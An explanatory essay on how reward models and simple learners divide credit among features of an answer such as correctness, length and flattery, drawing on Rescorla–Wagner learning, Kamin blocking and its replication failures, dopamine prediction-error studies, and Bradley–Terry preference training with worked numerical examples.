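# Credit assignment across features in reward models and value learning

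## What does it mean to credit a feature?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a learner's behaviour led to the feedback it received. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961 for machines that make many decisions before finding out whether they succeeded. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) collects six later paraphrases of his question, nearly all about how much an earlier action contributed to a later outcome. A closely related problem arises within a single output when one piece of feedback covers all its properties.

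Suppose a user asks an AI assistant why bread dough needs salt. The assistant gives a correct four-paragraph explanation that opens by complimenting the user on a perceptive question, and a rater gives it a score of 1. The score might reflect the correct chemistry, the thoroughness, the compliment or some mixture, and we can't tell which from the number alone. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, a study of human learning, gives the similar example of a cook who would know what to repeat if told the seasoning was perfect, but not if told only "great dinner!"

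Here, a feature is any property of an output that can vary, such as its correctness, its length, or how flattering its tone is. A scalar reward is a single number given as feedback on the whole output. The learner credits a feature when it changes the feature's weight in response to that reward.

### Where the score comes from

Training a language model with reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries. People can't rate them all, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start from a language model that already follows instructions and collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human or AI judgement about which answer is better. They use these pairs to train the reward model to give each answer a single score. The reward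 model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a number. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, and only the difference between the two scores matters.

Raters choose the answer they prefer without giving reasons. If that answer is correct and also eighty words longer than the other, the reward model gets the same training signal whether the rater cared about correctness or length. Lambert writes that the reward model learns which features of the text are better than others, which is a fair description, but the model isn't given a list of those features.

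The policy is the model that produces the outputs. During training, it writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens in the high-scoring answers more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each new token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The reward is typically zero at every step until the last, when the finished response receives its score.

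A property such as correctness has to be credited twice before it affects what the assistant does, first in the reward model (from the raters' choices) and then in the policy (from the reward model's scores), and either step can go wrong separately. Yang and colleagues also describe rewards that need no learned model, such as checking a final answer or running a program's tests. These avoid the reward model's mistakes, but a program that passes its tests still gets one number for everything in it.

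### The update rule

The simplest learner that can credit features just adds them up. Let φ₁ stand for correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and φ₂ for length, with 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The learner's score is

r = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it has learned so far. Then the feedback R arrives. The prediction error is R − r, the difference between the feedback received and the feedback the learner expected. Each weight then changes by

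Δwᵢ = η · (R − r) · φᵢ

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In words: the weight change is the learning rate times the error times the feature's value. That change is the feature's credit (or, if negative, its blame).

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published this rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a tone or a light predicts food. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives it from gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent reduces the squared prediction error by changing each weight a small amount, in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For weight i, that slope is proportional to (R − r)·φᵢ, which gives the rule.

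The two weight updates share the same error and differ only in the feature's value. A feature that is absent therefore gets no credit, and two features present at the same strength get equal credit even if one is irrelevant, because the rule has no term for what caused the reward.

For example, suppose η is 0.1, both weights start at zero, and the learner is trained only on correct, long answers, each of which earns R = 1. On the first answer, r is 0, the error is 1, and both weights rise to 0.1. On the second, r is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and both rise to 0.18. Both weights converge to 0.5. The learner then predicts the reward perfectly, but half of its prediction comes from length. Any other pair of weights that sums to 1, including 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, would fit these answers equally well. The even split therefore comes from the starting weights and the way the features are coded.

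The split also depends on how the features are coded. Suppose the learner records length in hundreds of words and the answers all run to 200 words, so that φ₂ is 2. Each error then gives length twice as much credit as correctness. The weights settle at 0.2 and 0.4, and length accounts for 0.8 of a predicted reward of 1, although only the units have changed. Nobody chooses units inside a neural network, but the rough counterpart is how strongly a property shows up in the network's internal state, and there is no particular reason for that to match how much the raters care about the property.

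Answers in which the features come apart are what sorts this out. Say the rater in fact rewards correctness and nothing else, and the learner, sitting at 0.5 and 0.5, now meets every combination:

| Answer | φ₁ | φ₂ | Score r | Reward R | Error | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0 |
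| Wrong, long | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for the correct short answer is too low. Correctness is the only feature present, so it gets the credit and its weight rises. The score for the wrong long answer is too high, so length gets the blame and its weight falls. With enough passes through the table, the weight on correctness reaches 1 and the weight on length reaches 0. At the starting weights, all of the learning comes from the two middle rows, so a learner trained on few such answers will correct its weights slowly, if at all. The order of the data also matters. If length had already reached a weight of 1 before the learner saw its first correct answer, correct long answers would produce no error, and the weight on correctness would not rise. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

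Correctness and length are useful example features. Raters presumably want correctness, and anyone can measure length by counting words. Lambert mentions length bias among the unexpected difficulties of training on human feedback.

A real reward model only partly resembles a two-feature sum. Its final layer is a weighted sum, but of the many numbers that make up the network's internal state, and none of those is labelled "correctness" or "length". The earlier layers also change during training, so the features shift while the weights on them are being learned. The shared error applies more directly to a real network, because gradient descent on one example changes each weight in proportion to the same error, multiplied by how strongly that weight affected the score.

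Psychologists have fitted the same rule to people. Talwar, Cormack and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*, used a task in which participants choose between two patterns and learn only whether the choice was right. For most of the task, each pattern combines a line figure and a shape. A single feature, such as one particular line figure, determines the right choice, but participants aren't told which. The researchers' starting model sums the weights of a pattern's features and updates all of them by the same error. When new lines and shapes replace the old ones, this model can't carry over the lesson that lines are what matter, so the researchers added an adjustable weight for attention to lines and another for attention to shapes.

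In neuroscience, attention is one possible way to direct a shared error to particular features. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* describes much the same problem, in which several features could receive credit for an outcome although only one is relevant. In one model it discusses, dopamine carries a single error signal that is the same for all features, and a chemical tag marks the connections that belong to the attended feature. The error then acts on the tagged connections. This would solve the problem if the animal was already attending to the relevant feature when the outcome arrived, but would presumably make credit assignment worse if it wasn't.

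### Time, tokens and features

Most research on credit assignment is about credit across time, meaning which steps in a sequence deserve credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on language models, describes agents that work for ten to more than a hundred turns and find out only at the end whether the task succeeded. At each turn, the agent calls the model and then a tool or website. If the agent makes a bad tool call at turn 3 and training applies one penalty to the whole episode, dozens of sound later steps receive the same penalty.

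Credit can also be assigned across the tokens of a model's answer. Zhang reports that a single reasoning answer runs from about 500 tokens on easy mathematics to more than 30,000 on hard competition problems. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt from that answer's own reward. The advantage does for the policy what the prediction error does for the simple learner above. GRPO then applies that one number to every token, which Zhang calls crude but workable for shorter answers. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fills in every argument of a tool call correctly but leaves out a required tag. The penalty for the missing tag also applies to the correct arguments.

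"Structural credit assignment" already has two meanings, and neither is credit across features. Pignatelli and colleagues use it for dividing credit among the parameters of a network. Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser (2024), in *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, use it for finding out which decision caused which outcome. In their first experiment, 48 people made two choices per trial and saw two coloured outcomes, without being told which colour went with which choice. Most of them worked it out, scoring 68% on a later test of the mapping, where guessing would give 50%. Winning on one choice's outcome still made them somewhat more likely to repeat the other choice, so some credit went to the wrong choice. Wurm and colleagues propose a model that keeps one learner for each possible mapping and shifts control towards whichever learner's predictions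 produce less surprise, rather than dividing up the error. A learner could in principle treat "the score is for correctness" and "the score is for length" as rival hypotheses in the same way, but it would still need answers for which the two predict different scores.

Credit across features is assigned to properties of a response, and knowing exactly which steps and words deserve credit doesn't determine which properties do. Suppose the assistant writes "As you rightly suspected, salt strengthens the gluten", and an ideal method assigns the word "rightly" a credit of exactly +0.3. The update makes "rightly" more probable in that spot. Because the same network weights serve many contexts, it also strengthens some broader tendency, which might be confirming what is true, confirming whatever the user suspected, paying compliments, or using more words than necessary. The word does all of these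 at once, and the +0.3 doesn't determine which tendency is strengthened. Length is especially awkward to credit because every word adds to it, including the words that make the answer correct.

One of Zhai and colleagues' examples has the same structure, and a computer can check every property in it. A model writes a database query that reads from a table called "telefone", which does not exist; the right table is "phone". That one word stops the query from running and from returning the right result, which are scored by two different rewards. Their method has to limit how much credit a token can accumulate when several rewards assign credit to it.

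*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how the two questions relate. It trains a model against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet, and lays out credit as a grid with one row for each criterion and one column for each token. Ordinary training adds up the rows and gives every token the same total, so opposite credits cancel. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, accuracy and tone, and half the answers in a group meet each one. An answer that meets the first and fails the second earns +0.25 for accuracy and −0.25 for tone, so its total is zero and the policy learns nothing from it about either. Dividing each criterion's credit more carefully among tokens does not determine what the criteria should be. Someone has to write them down, and a property that no one listed, such as flattery, gets no row of its own but can still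 increase along with the criteria it happens to accompany. When raters only pick the better of two answers, there are no rows because no one has supplied any criteria.

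## When does a known cue block learning about a new one?

A learner that already predicts the reward from an answer's length has no prediction error left to drive learning about correctness. Leon Kamin made this effect, called blocking, famous with experiments on rats in the 1960s. In his procedure, an electric shock follows a warning signal whatever the rat does (Kamin, 1967, *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*). A rat that fears the signal works less for food during the signal, so experimenters measure the fear by how far the work drops. They divide the rat's responses while the signal is on by the sum of those responses and its responses in an equal period just before. A ratio of 0 means the rat stopped completely, and 0.5 means the signal made no difference.

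*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes the three phases of Kamin's blocking experiment. First, one group of rats heard a noise (cue A) before each shock. Next, the same rats got the noise together with a light (cue B) before each shock. Finally, Kamin turned on the light alone. A control group skipped the first phase. The control rats feared the light strongly and the pretrained rats hardly at all. Both groups had seen the light come before a shock equally often, so pairing alone could not explain the difference. Kamin concluded that learning needs surprise, and that the noise had already made the shock unsurprising to the pretrained rats.

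Kamin's control rats also received fewer shocks in total, which could itself matter. Some later experimenters replaced the control group's first phase with unsignalled outcomes. Others trained the control group on a different cue, C, for the same number of trials, then gave both groups A and B together. Maes and colleagues used this second control, which psychologists generally regard as the most appropriate, because the groups get the same amount of training and differ only in whether the cue they already know is the one presented with B.

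### One error for all the cues present

Rescorla and Wagner wrote their 1972 rule in these terms:

ΔV_B = α_B · β · (λ − ΣV)

This is the update rule for correctness and length, written with different symbols. V_B is the weight of cue B, λ is the feedback, which here is the most strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the learner's prediction, summed over every cue present. The learning rate now has two parts, α_B, which represents how noticeable cue B is, and β, which depends on the outcome.

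Blocking depends on computing the error from the summed predictions of all cues present. Earlier theories gave each cue its own error, λ − V_B for cue B, so what had already been learned about A did not affect learning about B.

Suppose αβ is 0.2 for both cues and λ is 1. Each trial with A alone removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after 10 trials A's strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.893. When A and B are then trained together, only 0.107 of error remains. Both cues learn at the same rate, so they split this error equally and B ends with about 0.054. In control rats, A and B are both new and end with 0.5 each, as correctness and length did.

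| Trial with A and B together | Error, A pretrained | Credit to B | Error, both cues new | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.021 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.360 | 0.072 |
| All trials | | 0.054 | | 0.500 |

Blocking can be partial here. After only three trials alone, A would reach 0.488, and B would then gain 0.256, about half of what it gains in the control group.

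B would have approached 1 if it had been trained alone, so even the control group's 0.5 is a reduced value. Psychologists call this loss overshadowing, in which a cue ends up weaker because it was trained together with another cue from the start. The rule divides the credit in proportion to the cues' learning rates, so with a rate of 0.4 for a loud noise and 0.1 for a dim light, the noise would end with 0.8 and the light with 0.2. A weak response to B is therefore evidence of blocking only when compared with a control group that also learned about B together with another cue.

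The rule also predicts that a stronger outcome can undo blocking. If the shock becomes stronger when B first appears, so that λ rises from 1 to 2, the error rises from 0.107 to 1.107, and B ends at 0.554 instead of 0.054. Kamin found this effect too, and it is called unblocking. The rule explains the effects of a smaller outcome less well. If λ fell to 0.5, the error would be −0.393, and B would end at about −0.196, predicting a reduced outcome. Yet experimenters have also found unblocking when the reward shrinks, with animals treating the new cue as a sign of reward.

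Neural networks trained by gradient descent show an effect similar to blocking called gradient starvation, in which a quickly learned feature shrinks the training signal for other features. Some theories of how agents acquire values also rely on blocking. So it matters whether a shared error causes blocking in animals and how reliably blocking occurs.

### Attention, and comparison at test

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that blocked animals learn to ignore the new cue. On his theory, each cue has its own error, and its α, the attention it receives, changes with experience. A cue gains attention when it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and loses attention when it doesn't. B loses attention because it appears with a cue that already predicts the shock. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that an animal attends to a cue when the outcomes that follow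 it have been surprising, and stops once it can predict them. This accounts for unblocking with a smaller reward, because a reward that is smaller than expected is as surprising as one that is larger.

These theories and the Rescorla–Wagner rule make different predictions for the first trial with A and B together. Attention to B can fall only after the animal has seen that B is redundant, so B should gain an ordinary amount of credit on that trial. In the table above, it gains about a tenth of that. Another test is to train the blocked cue by itself afterwards, which should be slow if the animal has learned to ignore it. Rabbits that had failed to learn an eyeblink response to a light, because a tone blocked it, later learned that response as fast as rabbits with no such history. At least for this kind of learning, the evidence favours the shared error over learned inattention.

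Under Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel's 1988 comparator hypothesis, blocking arises entirely when the animal is tested. During training, the animal still learns that the shock follows B, that B occurs with A, and that the shock follows A. When B then appears alone, it reminds the animal of A, and the animal responds to B only to the extent that B predicts the shock better than A does.

On that account, if the experimenter now presents A many times without shock, so that the animal stops fearing it, the comparison should favour B and the response to B should appear, although B has had no further training. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported this recovery in 1999, but Peter Holland found none in similar experiments published the same year. The disagreement matters beyond rats, because a weight that was never learned needs a different remedy from one that was learned but is masked at test.

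### Explaining away

Blocking also looks like sound reasoning about causes. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have a probability of 0.2 on a given day, independently, and either is enough to make the ground wet. The ground stays dry with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it is wet with probability 0.36. Rain always wets the ground, so the probability of rain given wet ground is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain drops back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already explains the wet ground.

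Statisticians call this "explaining away", meaning that a possible cause becomes less probable once another cause accounts for the evidence. If something else explains the wet ground, the wet ground is no longer evidence for or against rain.

Blocking can arise without an error signal if a rat infers which cues cause the shock. Suppose A and B each have an independent 0.2 chance of being a cause, a cause always produces the shock, and nothing else does. A rat that has seen a shock follow A alone knows that A is a cause, so further shocks after A and B together leave the probability that B is a cause at 0.2. For a rat in the control group, which has only seen shocks follow the pair, that probability rises to 0.56.

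The two accounts make different predictions when the phases run in the opposite order, a design called backward blocking. The animal first sees A and B together before the shock, then A alone before the shock. Under inference, the order of the evidence makes no difference. The probability that B causes the shock is 0.56 after the first phase and falls to 0.2 after the second, although B never appeared in the second phase. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, A and B each reach a strength of 0.5 in the first phase. A then climbs to 1 while B stays at 0.5, because the rule updates only the cues that are present.

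People and some animals do lower their estimate of B after such training, though the effect is often weaker than ordinary blocking and vanishes under some conditions. The effect counts against the original rule and in favour of inference, but it isn't conclusive, because two other accounts also predict it. Under the comparator hypothesis, extra training strengthens the cue with which the animal compares B. In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman revised the original rule by giving a negative learning rate to an absent cue that the present cue calls to mind. If that rate were −0.1 in the example, B would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 while A rose to 1.

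If blocking comes from inference, it should also depend on how the learner believes causes combine, an effect that no fixed learning rate reproduces. Suppose allergens are additive, so that eating two causes a worse reaction than eating one. If a meal of A and B produces only the reaction that A produces alone, B must be harmless. If two allergens together cause no more than one does, the same meal gives little evidence about B. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* describes a test of this with 200 people, who judged foods from the reactions that followed them. They rated blocked foods as less allergenic than comparison foods (0.55 against 0.61). Blocking was stronger in the additive version of the task (0.51 against 0.59), but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.136). There is also some support from rats. Tom Beckers and colleagues reported in 2006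 that blocking was weaker in rats whose earlier training had shown that two cues together brought no more than one.

### Fifteen failures to replicate

Studies have reported blocking in humans, rats, rabbits, honeybees and snails. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, also report it in crickets that learned to associate an odour with salt water. Beckers's group at KU Leuven tried to establish a reliable blocking procedure for rodents but could not. Maes and colleagues report all 15 attempts they could document. These were run with mice and rats in three laboratories, using both shocks and food, and none produced a statistically significant blocking effect.

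For their last attempt, Maes and colleagues copied a published experiment that had found blocking. They registered the plan in advance and used 60 rats, enough for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For 15 days, one sound predicted food for half the rats and a different sound predicted it for the other half. All of them then had five days in which the first sound and a light together predicted food. The pretraining worked, since the rats searched for food more often during the sound they had learned about. Yet both groups responded equally little to the light alone. The rats could see the light, since they responded to it after one day of light and food without the sound. They conclude that the sound had overshadowed the light equally in both groups.

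Pooling the 15 experiments, they calculated a Bayes factor of 0.13, so the results are about 7.7 times as probable if there is no blocking effect as if there is one. They think blocking depends heavily on details of procedure that nobody has identified, and that journals have mostly published the successful experiments. They don't claim that blocking never occurs.

Fabian Soto argued in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2018) that these failures were unsurprising. In ten of the 15 experiments, A and B came from the same sense, usually hearing. According to Soto, several newer models treat a pair of similar cues more like a single new cue than like a sum. A's strength then carries over only partly to the pair, so the outcome is still somewhat surprising and B gains credit. In three more experiments, including the 60-rat one, even the control animals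 barely responded to B, which left little for blocking to reduce. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can also produce this weak response. If the sound's learning rate were nine times the light's, the light would end with only a tenth of the credit in the control group.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that other laboratories have obtained blocking with two cues from the same sense. The models Soto cites predict no blocking at all only if the animal treats the pair as wholly new, and nobody had said beforehand that it would. If the rats had found the pair unfamiliar, their responses should have dropped when B was added to A. Five of the same-sense experiments measured this, and only two showed any drop, neither significant.

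Maes and colleagues also defend their sample sizes, arguing that each of the ten same-sense experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking. If so, the chance that all ten would miss a real effect is at most 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But the 70% is based on effect sizes from published experiments. If journals mostly print successes, as they suspect, those effect sizes are too large and the real chance of detection was lower. This objection doesn't support the textbook picture, because it assumes that blocking is weaker than the literature suggests.

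Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, blames failures to find blocking on the choice of cues, the repeated test trials and the reliance on one kind of control group. Overshadowing is also unreliable. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions that weaken it in rats, including long training, long cues and trials close together. The effect of long training is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which predicts that the split between two cues is permanent once reached.

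This dispute weakens the case for blocking more than the case for a shared error. Soto notes that the Rescorla–Wagner model never rested on blocking alone, and some of its other support comes from a prediction that depends on summing the cues' strengths. Suppose cues A and B are each trained alone until their strength reaches 1, then presented together with the same outcome. The sum is 2 and the error is −1, so both cues should lose strength even though every trial still brings the full outcome. Rescorla reported this effect, called overexpectation, in 1970. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the summed error as a first approximation and to measure blocking in each new case.

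### When the rat starts the trial

Whether cues compete can depend on who controls the trials. In *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* (Kang, Reverte and colleagues, 2021), eight rats started each trial themselves using a nose port. Each of eight other rats was paired with one of these and received the same events at the same times, but could not control them. The gaps between trials averaged only about ten seconds, a spacing that usually weakens competition between cues.

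The rats first learned that sugar water always followed one light and never followed another. Then a different new sound accompanied each light, and sugar water followed every time. The sound paired with the first light was redundant because that light already predicted sugar water, while the sound paired with the second light was the only cue that predicted it. Rats that started their own trials responded less to the redundant sound, an effect called blocking. Their partners responded equally to both sounds.

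A further experiment tested which of the two ways of assigning credit the rats used. Reward still always followed the good light when it appeared alone, but only 75% of the time when its sound was present. Reward followed the worthless light 25% of the time when its sound was present, and never when it appeared alone. A learner that tracked how often each sound preceded reward would prefer the good light's sound. A learner that summed the values of the cues to predict reward would settle near 1 for the good light, −0.25 for its sound, 0 for the worthless light and +0.25 for its sound, so it would prefer the worthless light's sound. The rats with control preferred that sound, while the rats without control showed no preference.

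Inattention doesn't explain this, because the passive rats did at least as well as the others on a harder task in which two cues each predicted reward alone but not when presented together. Kang and colleagues suggest that choosing gives positive prediction errors more weight, so the good light reaches full strength sooner and leaves less to learn about its sound. With that assumption, their simulations of the standard rule reproduce the main results, but they also predict stronger overall responding in the rats with control, which didn't appear. The groups were also small. If the suggestion is right, the shared error works the same way in both groups, and the groups differ in how much the rats have learned about the first cue by the time the second arrives.

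### What dopamine carries

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the error term in the rule. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review, describes the recordings from macaque monkeys that led to this idea in the 1990s. In those recordings, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons fired more for unexpected rewards, less when an expected reward didn't arrive, and no differently when a reward came as expected. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* also reports that these neurons don't react when no reward follows a blocked cue, but do react when a reward follows it, as if the cue had never come to predict reward.

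Those results are correlational. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether the signal causes learning by supplying the missing error artificially. In rats with a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, the researchers could switch those neurons on with light from an optical fibre. The rats learned over about two weeks that a sound predicted sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water came as before. A separate experiment confirmed that rats normally learn little about the lamp under these conditions. During the four days, one group received one second of stimulation with each delivery of sugar water, a second group received it between trials, and a third received the laser light but lacked the protein.

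On the first test of the lamp alone, the rats stimulated at the moment of reward responded more strongly than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between groups was only a trend (p = 0.055), so the evidence that some learning came back is clearer than the evidence about how much. The stimulation didn't seem to work by making the sugar more enjoyable, since in a separate test rats showed no preference for a flavour paired with stimulation over one without it.

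Researchers still dispute what the stimulation teaches. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulation helped rats learn which event followed which cue but gave the cues themselves no value. If the same is true of Steinberg's rats, they may have learned that the lamp goes with sugar water, rather than adding to a single weight for how good the lamp is. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on work by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, describes dopamine responses that follow prediction errors, where the prediction depends on what the animal believes is happening in the task. An animal could therefore use reasoning about hidden causes to make a prediction, then learn from the error in that prediction.

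Steinberg and colleagues also argue that the brain can't be calculating a separate error for each cue, because training on one cue would then never affect learning about another. Later recordings have complicated that picture. In a study described in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, mice ran along a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. Nearly all of the 303 dopamine neurons recorded in 20 mice responded alike to the reward, but their activity differed widely during the run. Some tracked the mouse's position, and others tracked the direction of its gaze or the towers on one side.

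The feature-specific error model, published in 2024, explains this by splitting the error into channels, one for each feature. In a trial with a single outcome, channel i carries

δᵢ = R/N − wᵢ·φᵢ

where N is the number of channels. Added together, the channels give R − r, the ordinary shared error. The model implies that a neuron that responds to towers really reports the tower's effect on the expected reward, and the mouse recordings bear this out. Neurons that responded to towers fired more for a tower on the side already ahead, which made a reward more likely, than for one on the side behind. Another 2024 study, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, found visual signals in dopamine neurons that fit the same model, though its researchers note that these could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual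 area of the midbrain.

Whether separate error channels change which cue gets credit depends on how much their signals mix on the way back to the connections that learn. Suppose cues A and B each have a channel, and a reward of 1 is split equally between the channels. If the signals mix completely, every connection receives their sum, and A's prediction rises to 1 in the first phase. When B is added, A's channel carries an error of −0.5 and B's carries +0.5. These sum to zero, so A blocks B. If the signals never mix, A's prediction stops at its channel's share of 0.5. B's channel still carries an error of 0.5 when B is added, so B learns as much as it would have without A's earlier training, and no blocking occurs.

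The 2024 model assumes complete mixing by default. The anatomy gives this some support, since a single dopamine axon branches across a wide area and dopamine spreads beyond the synapses where it is released. Partial mixing would make blocking strong between features that share a channel and weak between features that don't. If sight and hearing had separate channels, a sound should fail to block a light. Soto's argument instead implies stronger blocking between cues from different senses. Kamin's noise blocked a light, and so did the sound in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, so at least in those two procedures, the error that reached the light must have included the sound's prediction.

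## Do features compete inside a reward model?

A reward model learns from a rater's choices, never from a number that it could compare with its own score, so training needs a way to turn a choice into an error. The usual way comes from a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p, always above zero, and answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). As Lambert explains, developers usually rewrite each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the answer's score. The probability then becomes

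P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 3 gives 0.953 and a gap of −3 gives 0.047. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum.

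### The error in a pair

Training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For the simple learner with one weight per feature,

d = w₁·Δφ₁ + w₂·Δφ₂

where Δφ₁ is how much more correct the chosen answer is and Δφ₂ is how much longer it is. The slope of log σ(d) with respect to d is 1 − σ(d), and d rises by Δφᵢ for each unit of wᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the update:

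Δwᵢ = η · (1 − σ(d)) · Δφᵢ

The error, 1 − σ(d), is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. All the features share it, as all the cues share the error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But here the error is multiplied by the feature's difference within the pair, so a flattering tone that both answers have gets no credit, however much raters like it. Also unlike the Rescorla–Wagner error, this error never reaches zero, though it shrinks as the gap d widens.

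The reward model never receives the rater's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. A reward model has difficulty learning whether the final answer is correct, because that takes symbolic checking, and relies instead on how detailed the solution is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs to train the policy itself, without a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β log(p/p₀), where p is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. It applies the same loss to the gap between two such scores. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out the case in which the policy's log-probabilities come from weighted sums of features. The update is the same as the one above with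 β included, so the worked examples that follow apply to both reward models and DPO.

### When length has a head start

Suppose earlier training has left length with a weight of 3 and correctness with a weight of 0. Each new pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, one long and one short, and the rater always picks the correct one. With η = 1, credit is the error times the difference.

| Pair | Gap d | Error | Credit to correctness | Credit to length |
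|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights at 0, correct answer is longer | 0 | 0.500 | +0.500 | +0.500 |
| Length at 3, correct answer is longer | 3 | 0.047 | +0.047 | +0.047 |
| Length at 3, correct answer is shorter | −3 | 0.953 | +0.953 | −0.953 |

The second row shows blocking. The reward model already gave the right answer a 95% chance because it was longer, so correctness gets less than a tenth of the credit it would get from a fresh start. In the third row, length points to the wrong answer, the error is close to its maximum, and correctness gets almost twice the fresh-start credit. A model that already favors length therefore learns correctness more slowly from pairs in which the features agree and faster from pairs in which they conflict. On the first update, the two effects cancel out if half the pairs conflict.

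If all the pairs are like the second row, both weights rise by the same amount at each update, so the weight on length stays exactly 3 above the weight on correctness. After 10 updates, the weight on correctness is 0.35, compared with 1.51 for a reward model that started with both weights at zero. After 1,000 updates, it is 2.3, compared with 3.8. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, Kamin's pretrained rats should stop learning about the light once the prediction matches the shock. Here the error never reaches zero, so the weight on correctness keeps rising, though more and more slowly, and its gap from the model that started at zero settles at 1.5.

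Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every update. That would eventually remove the lead, because it takes more from the larger weight. The two features would then share the credit equally, which is still wrong if raters care only about correctness.

### When some pairs conflict

Now start both weights at zero. In 80% of the pairs the correct answer is the longer one, in the other 20% it is the shorter one, and the rater still always picks it. Write e₁ for the error on an agreeing pair and e₂ for the error on a conflicting pair. Averaged over the data, each update adds

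0.8·e₁ + 0.2·e₂ to the weight on correctness, and

0.8·e₁ − 0.2·e₂ to the weight on length.

Both errors start at 0.5, so the first update is 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for length. Length gets 60% as much credit as correctness, even though the raters ignore length. The table shows the results of running this calculation for 10,000 updates, from a fresh start and from the head start in the previous example.

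| Updates | Correctness (fresh start) | Length (fresh start) | Correctness (length starts at 3) | Length (length starts at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 4.35 | 0.72 | 4.36 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.68 | 0.70 | 6.68 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.99 | 0.69 | 8.99 | 0.69 |

From the fresh start, the length weight w₂ climbs to about 0.74 after some 20 updates, then settles back towards 0.69. It stops moving when 0.8·e₁ = 0.2·e₂, where e₁ is the error on an agreeing pair and e₂ is the error on a conflicting pair, so e₂ has to be four times e₁. Once the gap d is large on both kinds of pair, each error is close to e⁻ᵈ. The gap is w₁ + w₂ on an agreeing pair and w₁ − w₂ on a conflicting pair, so the ratio e₂/e₁ is e raised to 2w₂. This ratio equals 4 when w₂ = ½·ln 4 = ln 2, or about 0.69. If 99% of the pairs agreed,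 w₂ would settle at about 2.3 by the same calculation.

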